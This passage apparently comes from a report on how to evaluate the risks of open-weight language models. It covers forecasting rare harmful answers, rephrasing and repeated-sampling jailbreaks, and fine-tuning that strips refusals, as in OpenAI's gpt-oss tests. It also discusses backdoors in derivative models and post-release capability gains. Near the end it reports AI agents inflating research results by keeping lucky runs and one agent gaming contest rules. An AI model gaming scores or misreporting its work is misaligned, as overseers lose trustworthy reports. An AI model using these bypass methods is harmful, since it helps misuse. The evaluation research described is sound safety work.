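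The publisher of an open-weight model does not see what people type into copies on their own computers. Public data, such as WildChat conversations, can partly fill the gap. When OpenAI repeated its exercise with WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still low enough to be useful for ordinary chat. But people who run a model privately may ask it things they would never type into a company's website. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even two sets of queries that are almost identical by common statistical measures can have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough.

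A forecast that assumes users do not adapt may be too low, because an attacker who gets a refusal will usually try something else. Even rewording that isn't designed to evade a refusal can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues used another model to rephrase a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the worst of 25 versions.

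An attacker's repeated use of one method is easier to forecast than the invention of a new one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who repeats one method until it works. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. In one comparison, the method that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. The prediction holds only for the chosen method and set of requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change with different requests.

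Attackers can adapt to closed models too, but open weights let them calculate which changes to a prompt will raise the chance of a harmful answer. Ten thousand steps of this search can find prompts far more likely to produce a harmful answer than those found with ten thousand random queries, so the number of queries, n, no longer measures how thoroughly people have searched. Angell and colleagues note that low-compute estimates of elicitation probability could guide an attacker's search.

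The forecast assumes that the model stays unchanged, but fine-tuning can change the probability of a harmful answer for every query at once. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in a million attempts, and a user then trains it to stop refusing. It may now answer almost every time, so the original forecast no longer holds for that version. Evaluators then need to test modified models to find out whether the answer would help somebody cause harm. Developers of closed models change them too, but they can repeat the forecast before each update.

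### What an open-weight developer can still forecast

Many people will run the published version as it is, for ordinary purposes. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records is not trying to make it fail, and its future queries may resemble its past ones. Forecasts are well suited to failures in these settings, such as unsafe medical advice or insecure code. The developer does not need to know the exact number of queries to forecast the worst one. In the worked example, a tenfold error in n changes the forecast from 4.6% to 13%. But the total number of failures grows in proportion to use, so the same error would change a forecast of that total tenfold.

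For deliberate misuse, an alarming forecast is more informative than a reassuring one. If the unmodified model is likely to give dangerous help somewhere in a million queries, attackers who can also adapt their prompts and retrain the model should find it easier still to get that help. A reassuring forecast applies only to people who do neither. The developer should also decide beforehand whether overestimating or underestimating the risk is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities as low as one in a billion in very small models. One method usually did best when both errors counted equally, but when underestimates counted more, a method that tended to overestimate could beat it. Counting underestimates more seems right for an open-weight release, because nobody can reverse it.

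Forecasts can also help evaluators decide how to search for failures. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. They picked the better option 63% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

Finally, anyone who modifies an open-weight model can measure it again. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a technique that compares a model's word probabilities before and after safety fine-tuning. It exaggerates the difference in reverse until a known failure becomes common enough to count, then works back to the fine-tuned model's failure rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the technique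 can estimate failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. It needs full access to both versions of the model, which the public has if both are published. But somebody still has to specify the failure and run the test, and the maker of a derivative designed to be harmful has no reason to do so.

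## How do evaluators test a model that its users will change?

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make the model. They asked it questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version intended for the public scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues report both results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

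An ordinary test score doesn't show what a model knows, because the test measures knowledge and refusals together. Anyone who has the weights can change both. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish tests of a model with its safeguards in place from tests of a version that never refuses. They argue that tests of the safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because new ways around the safeguards keep appearing.

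Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, which affects the choice between opening a model and keeping it closed. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, Bowen and colleagues think that its developer may be able to offer it through a restricted interface, but that publishing the weights would clearly be unsafe. A model that rarely refuses may still be fit to publish if it is too weak to do much damage. Refusals do some good even in an open-weight model because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. But evaluators cannot rely on refusals to stop the people they are most worried about.

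Evaluators can instead modify the model themselves and test the result. This gives a higher lower bound on what users could extract from the weights, although Tse and colleagues describe it as a way to get a tighter upper bound. Suppose a model scores 10% on a dangerous task as released and 40% after the evaluators retrain it. The model can then reach at least 40%, but another team might get it to 60%. The 40% is a ceiling only for people with no better data, tools or skills than the evaluators, so calling it an upper bound assumes that attackers have none of these advantages.

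### Removing refusals and adding ability

Wallace and colleagues separate two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The first removes refusals and leaves the model's knowledge roughly unchanged. In their experiment, the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. The second trains the model to get better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. A company may also make a model more dangerous without malicious intent, by training it to be good at biology or computer security.

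*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of removing a model's safeguards. It estimates the model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after the safeguards are removed.

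Suppose a large model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. The product of the two rates is 0.035. If the model complies with 95% once its safeguards are gone, the product rises to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. For a small model that complies at the same rates but answers only 35% of the questions correctly, the gap is half as large.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widened with model size. The worked example suggests that this is because larger models contain more knowledge, which hardly affects the released version's score as long as the model's refusals hold. A developer who tests only that version could therefore publish increasingly large models with similar safety scores, even though each would be more dangerous than the last once someone removed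 its safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude. The multiple-choice questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and a model that guesses at random among four options will get a quarter of them right. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. The safety gap also covers only the removal of safeguards, not any ability that users add afterwards.

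### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

OpenAI's test covered both kinds of change. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this adversary, the researchers took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models, and trained it with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

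They wanted to find out whether the model could reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web, because earlier OpenAI models had done much better on biology tests with a browser. They also trained it on specialised biology questions. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added a set of procedures containing deliberate errors.

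They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
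| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | Too close to all three to separate |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

Even after the extra training, the model scored below the expert baseline at finding errors in procedures. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four further tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models.

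The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from high-school and university competitions, along with some of unrated difficulty, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They gave it a terminal, standard hacking tools and a web browser, and blocked the websites where people post solutions.

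The training made little difference. The model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and the score stayed below o3's. The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without hints.

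In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But the original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task, and the browser provided useful information for hacking only 4% of the time. Most of the model's hacking failures had little to do with hacking itself. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

A real attacker can keep trying, so Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to its success rates:

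share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the formula is the same as for a crowd of independent searchers. A lower α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. With p at 5%, for example, independent attempts would reach a 75% chance of success after about 27 tries, but with α at 0.5 it would take about 730.

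For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues call the method naive, and the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape at much larger numbers of attempts. They thought that an attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably could not. The attacker would also have to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy in a competition, where finding the hidden text proves success, but it can be much harder elsewhere.

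According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High capability level, and OpenAI published the weights.

OpenAI has released more capable models since o3, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the first GPT-6 models. Even in July 2025, before gpt-oss came out, it had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The comparison with o3 still supports the conclusion about gpt-oss, because o3 marked a fixed level of danger that does not change when better models appear. But the result cannot be assumed to hold for newer open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

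### Was it the worst case?

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many code-breaking puzzles, for example, but no real "zero-day" flaws (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about). They used simple scaffolding, although other researchers had got better results from systems in which one copy of a model keeps track of a task and hands parts of it to other copies. They also did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

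The simple scaffolding seems the most serious of these for hacking, because better scaffolding might correct weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. The researchers did try other methods, such as having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, but none improved its score by more than four percentage points. They also point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent before its release. This is fair evidence that they had exhausted the simple methods, but not that an elaborate one would fail.

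OpenAI's o4-mini was about as good as gpt-oss on general tests and was trained on roughly twice as much biology, yet it did no better on the biology tests once both models had stopped refusing. This suggests that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the documents that had been filtered out of its data.

The researchers applied malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss but not to the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the rivals could become. The added harm from releasing gpt-oss may therefore have been even smaller than the study suggests. This limitation does not affect the estimate of what gpt-oss itself can do.

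The study also covered only two areas. OpenAI's framework tracks a third, AI's ability to improve itself, but Wallace and colleagues did no special training for it because they thought the model was far from the High level. They acknowledge that the release might have unintended effects in areas they did not measure. For example, Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a risk that biology and hacking scores don't measure.

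OpenAI invited outsiders to review its method. One of them, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. The review clearly improved the test. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, which made the fourth, on finding errors in procedures, especially important. OpenAI then corrected a version of that fourth test that had overstated performance, and trained gpt-oss on more material like it.

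OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it had the right to approve METR's published account. It also left better-resourced actors out of the threat model. METR notes that this would have excluded a biology start-up that did major retraining and then published its own weights for others to build on. The "worst case" is therefore the worst that one fairly rich and skilled adversary could do with the methods available in mid-2025.

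METR's remaining concern was how OpenAI defined "High". OpenAI told METR that it had fixed its thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check that the retrained model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the "High" threshold. METR described o3 as close to that threshold, and SecureBio's tests put the retrained gpt-oss about level with o3, so the retrained model may have been only slightly below the threshold in biology. The case for safety was stronger in hacking, where the model failed even on easy networks.

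### Too many changes to try

Besides fine-tuning a model, users can merge it with others, compress it, remove parts of it or edit its internal activity while it runs. Casper and colleagues argue that a full test would cover all of these changes, but that trying every version of every attack would take too much computing power.

Suppose evaluators consider eight kinds of change, and for each kind they try ten sets of data, ten lengths of training and ten sizes of adjustment. Testing every combination would take 8,000 experiments. Some tampering costs tens of dollars, and at $50 per experiment the whole set would cost $400,000. At $1 million each, about the scale of the attack OpenAI imagined, it would cost $8 billion. If users can also apply two changes one after the other, there are 64 million combinations.

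Many of these experiments would be nearly identical, so evaluators could skip most of them if they knew which ones mattered. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody yet has a general understanding of which ones do. A model that withstands one kind of tampering may be vulnerable to another, and small differences in the training data or settings can determine whether an attack works.

Research on safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning suggests how much a tester can miss. The inventors of these safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same safeguards, even the best last only several hundred training steps. One step may use many examples, so the size of the difference is unclear. But other teams have repeatedly broken safeguards that had passed their inventors'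 tests, which is a good reason to have outsiders attack a model before its release.

Users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment with a model whose training data had been filtered to limit what it learned about biological threats. It could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. A test of what is stored in the weights would have missed this, so evaluators need to give the model documents and a browser as well as retrain it.

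In practice, evaluators have to choose a few strong attacks and allow a margin for the rest. The choice is easier if they have identified a bottleneck capability, because they can put all their effort into strengthening it. OpenAI did something like this when it concentrated on errors in laboratory procedures. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers consider the whole range of versions users might make, and repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, tools or release method. They would allow an unrestricted release only if the remaining risk was broadly acceptable for modified versions as well as the original.

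### What a verdict on one model says about its derivatives

After a developer tests a model, finds it safe and publishes it, users fine-tune it, merge it with other models, build it into agents and upload the results, which other users then modify. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the developer's safety finding does not carry over to these derivatives. Users can remove the safety training for a few hundred dollars, so a model that passed may have derivatives that would fail, and no system exists for testing them before people use them. With each round of changes, the models in use may differ more from the one the developer tested.

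The argument is strongest against tests of the released version alone. A finding that the model refuses dangerous requests no longer holds once somebody removes the refusals. The results of a malicious fine-tuning test are more likely to hold after users change the model. If OpenAI's researchers could not make gpt-oss help a novice build a biological weapon, a hobbyist who fine-tunes it to write better fiction is unlikely to do so by accident. The evaluators have in effect tested a more dangerous derivative than almost any that users will make, so the result also covers milder ones in the same area of risk.

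But it covers only that area. A derivative can have faults that the original never had. For example, someone can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass between many people in several countries, which gives more people the chance to do this. Even thorough testing by the original developer could not have found a backdoor that was added later.

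Evidence that a model is dangerous carries over to modified versions more easily than evidence that it is safe. If the original model has a bias or a weakness that attackers can exploit, its derivatives may well inherit it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few models, a single flaw can make them all fail at once.

Somebody therefore has to test the modified models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives part of this job to the people who modify them. According to Tse and colleagues, anyone whose changes significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its legal "provider". This may work for a company with a product to sell, but it would hardly work for an anonymous user who uploads a harmful version on purpose. Hosting platforms could test what people upload, but Casper and colleagues report that the platforms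 already struggle to find the models that break their rules. Each tampering test also requires training the model further, which would be expensive to repeat for thousands of models.

### How often developers run these tests

Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' safety reports in 2025 and found that few covered a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's report on its closed model o1 was the best example. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which began, "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested a version without safeguards. In separate hacking tests, Meta described its models as "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. The report on DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety tests.

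The situation had not improved much by spring 2026. In March, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests done before release. In May, the research institute RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, in which Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They proposed four criteria for evaluations that account for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

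Casper worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent. Developers may do more testing than they publish, since a detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers. But Wallace and colleagues outlined their method without releasing the retrained model, and thought the benefit of openness outweighed the risk. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add safeguards that look good in an evaluation but are easy to remove.

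Some developers have published more since May, including Thinking Machines with its tests of fine-tuned Inkling models. In October, a group of Swiss universities and research centres released two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the dangers the group examined by hand before the release, which include weapons of mass destruction, hacking, child sexual abuse, disinformation, harmful health advice and the defamation of private individuals. The group also tested versions with the refusals removed and involved outside evaluators. Its list is broader than OpenAI's, but removing refusals is only the first half of what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. That step alone shows evaluators what a model can already do, but not how much more an attacker could teach it.

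Z.AI instead released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then offered the model more widely through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Governments could run such tests themselves, but the United States apparently does not test open-weight models this way. Little is public about the Trump administration's voluntary safety review for new AI models, but Tech Policy Press reports that it seems to exclude open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. If so, the developers of these models decide whether anyone tries to make them dangerous before the public can download them.

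## How much can a released model improve after the tests are over?

A developer can retrain its model only with the best methods available that year, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The published weights then stay the same while people find better ways to train and use them. Marks raised this worry about a changing world.

Three later developments can make a released model more capable in use. Someone may invent a better training method and apply it to the model, someone may write better scaffolding, or a stronger model may come out that can teach the older one or work alongside it.

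Scaffolding can bring the quickest gains, because it requires no training. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, on ARC, which measures abstract reasoning. The official test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from the model's memory. Software that kept the reasoning and condensed the older material raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. The weights were the same both times, and users could change the software around an open-weight model in the same way.

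A stronger model can teach an older one by writing examples for it to copy, or assist it by doing part of the work. Researchers found in 2026 that newer closed models can raise an older open-weight model's ability to do harm, so the combination Marks imagined is now known to work. Stronger models may also do the retraining. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had fine-tuned a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded prompt, although an employee later qualified this claim. If models learn to do this reliably, people will need much less skill to improve an old open-weight model.

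### What outsiders added to Qwen2.5-32B

In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. By the end of January 2025, a group based mainly at Stanford University and the University of Washington had made it much better at reasoning, using a method they describe in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

They collected 59,029 questions, many of them in mathematics, and had Google's closed model Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed questions that Alibaba's models could already solve, then chose 1,000 varied, difficult ones. Fine-tuning Qwen on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $20, not counting Gemini's answers or the researchers' time.

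They also added a simple piece of scaffolding, software that could stop the model from ending its reasoning and insert the word "Wait". This often led the model to check its work. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then corrected the answer to three after the software inserted "Wait".

| Test | Original model | After training on 1,000 examples | With "Wait" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
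| AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition maths problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The model went from solving 8 problems on AIME to 17. AIME is a small test, but the model also improved clearly on the other two. The improved model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on both maths tests but not on the science questions.

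The weights could do more than this. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples and reached 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues also released s1.1, a better version of their own model. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they replaced Gemini's examples with ones from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025.

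A well-informed tester in September 2024 knew that training a model to reason at length could greatly improve its maths, because OpenAI had announced its o1 models a week before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. But OpenAI had not explained its method and kept the models' full reasoning hidden, and the Gemini model that supplied the examples did not come out until December. The tester could have identified the ability but would have struggled to measure how much of it Qwen could acquire.

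The tester could still have made a rough estimate from the closed models. A guess that Qwen might soon match o1-preview's 44.6% on AIME would have been 12 points too low. OpenAI had also published a score of about 74% for the full o1 model, which it had not yet released, and that score would have been about right as a ceiling for early 2025.

Even a tester who had thought of the right method might have missed much of the gain. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen on 1,000 examples picked at random, it scored only 36.7% on AIME, improving less than half as much as it did with the 1,000 they had chosen. Training on all 59,000 examples produced a score of 53.3%, but used more than 50 times as much computing.

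### Had the ability been there all along?

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason from the trillions of words in its original training, and that their examples only activated the ability. An automated grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in those examples correct. This fits their explanation, since the examples seem to have taught a way of working more than facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, also describes the ability as latent in the weights.

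Evaluators may be able to find a latent ability before release, so it matters to them whether later training elicits an ability or creates one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a way to tell the two apart. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model more likely to produce something it could already produce with a realistic amount of sampling and searching. It creates an ability if it lets the model produce something it could not previously produce with that amount.

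For training that rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the relationship is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where a larger β holds the model closer to the original. Suppose a correct answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and all the other answers are wrong and earn no reward. If the reward divided by β is 4.6, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 100, and its probability rises to 1%. At 9.2 the probability is 50%, and at 13.8 it is 99%. Equal steps in the strength of training can therefore produce what looks like a sudden jump, even though the answer was there from the start.

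An evaluator who samples 100,000 answers to that question before release will almost certainly see the correct one. But long tasks are harder to test this way. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Training that raises the chance per step to 90% brings the success rate to 12%. Li and Liu argue that rewarding good answers is not enough to overcome odds this low, and that the model also needs search, rewards for intermediate steps or outside tools to help it keep its partial successes. If the model lacks necessary information, somebody must supply it.

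The Qwen case is hard to classify. Muennighoff and colleagues had the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still could not match the retrained version. The original model may have found correct answers that the majority vote discarded, since a correct answer that appears only three times in 64 can lose the vote. But training may also have added something new, because the examples came from a stronger model, and Li and Liu point out that such examples can pass on behaviour a model would not have produced alone.

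For a release decision, it matters less whether the ability was dormant or new than that someone raised the model's score from 8 AIME problems to 17. The distinction is useful mainly for choosing tests. Repeated sampling can reveal rare abilities, but failing to find one that way is weak evidence about what a new training method might achieve.

### Can anyone predict the ceiling?

Evaluators might estimate how good a model of a given size can become, instead of searching for future methods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study how high fine-tuned versions of a base model score, given the computing power used in the base model's original training. They use the scores of about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. Most of these are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of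 base models.

For each of six tests, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve:

ceiling = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

z is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, y₀ is the curve's lowest level, and L is the most that extra compute can add. a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. For a base model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations, the estimated ceiling is 54% on the hardest problems in a competition maths collection and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

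To see whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Those four tests were a set of graduate-level science questions, two collections of reasoning problems, and MMLU-Pro.

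More new models than expected beat the maths curve fitted to releases up to June 2024. The same happened, to a lesser extent, with the curve for a test of following exact instructions. The researchers also tested 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard, some as recent as March 2026. The old curves still fit the results on most tests, and the main exceptions were again in maths.

In a separate calculation, the estimated ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest maths problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. These figures include new base models with better original training, so they overstate how much anyone could improve a model released at the start. The Qwen case is better evidence of how much a released model can improve because the starting weights were the same.

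Later training seems to improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the ceiling that fine-tuned versions reach on MMLU-Pro, but far below it in maths. Longer reasoning may also help little on tasks that depend on knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports this result for 14 models given different amounts of time to think. A predicted ceiling may therefore be more reliable for a harm that depends on obscure facts than for one that depends on planning or solving puzzles, such as hacking. But users can supply missing facts through documents and web searches, so a model can do more than its own knowledge allows.

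A bigger difficulty in using these curves for safety is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately ignore the very best models, because a freak result may come from a model that saw the test answers during training. They mention a version of the tiny Llama-3.2-1B that scored 48% on the hardest maths problems when the next best scored 8%. Ignoring such results is sensible for a company planning its budget, but an evaluator of dangerous abilities needs to know about the best version anyone will make. With thousands of versions in circulation, the excluded 2% includes many models. Most makers of the models in the data were also trying to make them useful, so a curve fitted to their work may miss what training aimed at harm could achieve.

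Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling without extra compute. Their method would detect this when too many models in the next period exceed the old curve. That would be too late to change the release decision for an open-weight model that is already public.

### Could AI agents find the methods first?

If AI agents could invent next year's training methods now, evaluators could apply them before release. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a fine-tuning method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

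Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. After adjusting for the extra time, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance. If agents in 2024 had found 15% of the 30-point gain that Muennighoff and colleagues got on AIME, Qwen's estimated ceiling would have risen by 4.5 points.

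Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the scores. In a safety test, an inflated gain would at least overstate the risk rather than understate it, but evaluators would have to check all the work themselves to find out which methods really worked.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, apparently remembered the human method from their training data but still fell short of its published results, so inventing the idea was only part of the problem. MINT Research reports a similar result from CRUX, a Princeton project in which agents wrote AI research papers and the human researchers who graded the papers rejected them.

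Agents do better on narrower problems. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 set a new record, although it gamed the rules. Evaluators could already use agents for such work, including refining a known method of malicious fine-tuning. Owen and Bye tested only one human invention, and they think recent models would score far better than those of a year earlier, so their result may not hold for long. But even if an agent could invent one future method, evaluators would still have to guess at the rest, since users will have years to try them all.

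### How large a safety margin?

One commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* feared "substantial jumpy improvements" from new ways to fine-tune models, build datasets or write scaffolding, and thought it fairly plausible that such advances could let GPT-4 make a lot of money from cybercrime. The commenter put the chance of a sudden jump at perhaps 1% to 5% and was inclined to accept that risk, because a jump probably wouldn't threaten human survival and other dangers were larger.

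The commenter who proposed a safety margin based on past gains was replying to fears like this one. They accepted that a margin would not rule out something unprecedented, but thought it would at least reduce the risk.

Suppose evaluators decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of harmful tasks. Among the 20 earlier open-weight models they have records for, the largest improvement after release was 18 points. They therefore leave an 18-point margin and approve a new model only if it scores 32% or less after their own retraining. A model that scores 27% passes. If users later add 10 points, it reaches 37% and stays below the danger threshold, but if they add 30 points, as happened to Qwen on AIME, it reaches 57% and exceeds it.

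If the new model is a typical member of the same group as the 20 earlier ones, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the largest improvement. The new model therefore has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of beating the old record. With 99 earlier models, the chance would be 1%. These figures happen to match the commenter's range, so on this view the two sides disagreed only slightly.

But the calculation assumes that the past cases are independent and that the future resembles them. A new training method violates both assumptions, because it can raise many models' scores at once and by more than any earlier method. Twenty models released before anyone knew how to train for long reasoning are closer to one observation than to 20. Doubling the margin to 36 points would have kept the model in the example from being published, but it would also block every other model that scores above 14%, including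 many that would never have become dangerous.

The right margin also depends on the task. The same training and scaffolding raised Qwen's score by 30 points on AIME, 9 on MATH500 and about 11 on the science questions. Part of the difference is that Qwen started at 84% on MATH500 and had only 16 points left to gain. Measuring the odds of success avoids this problem, but the odds also rose unevenly, by a factor of about 3.6 on AIME, 2.5 on MATH500 and 1.5 on the science questions. A margin based on the science questions would have been much too small for competition maths. Evaluators therefore need data on past gains from tasks similar to the dangerous one, and few developers publish any.

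Marks imagined a different kind of margin, in which the best open-weight model stays two years behind the best closed one and society uses the closed model to detect and stop attacks. A released model could then improve a good deal without overtaking the defences against it. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well behind. They caution, however, that a comparison made at release is not enough to determine how much harm may follow.

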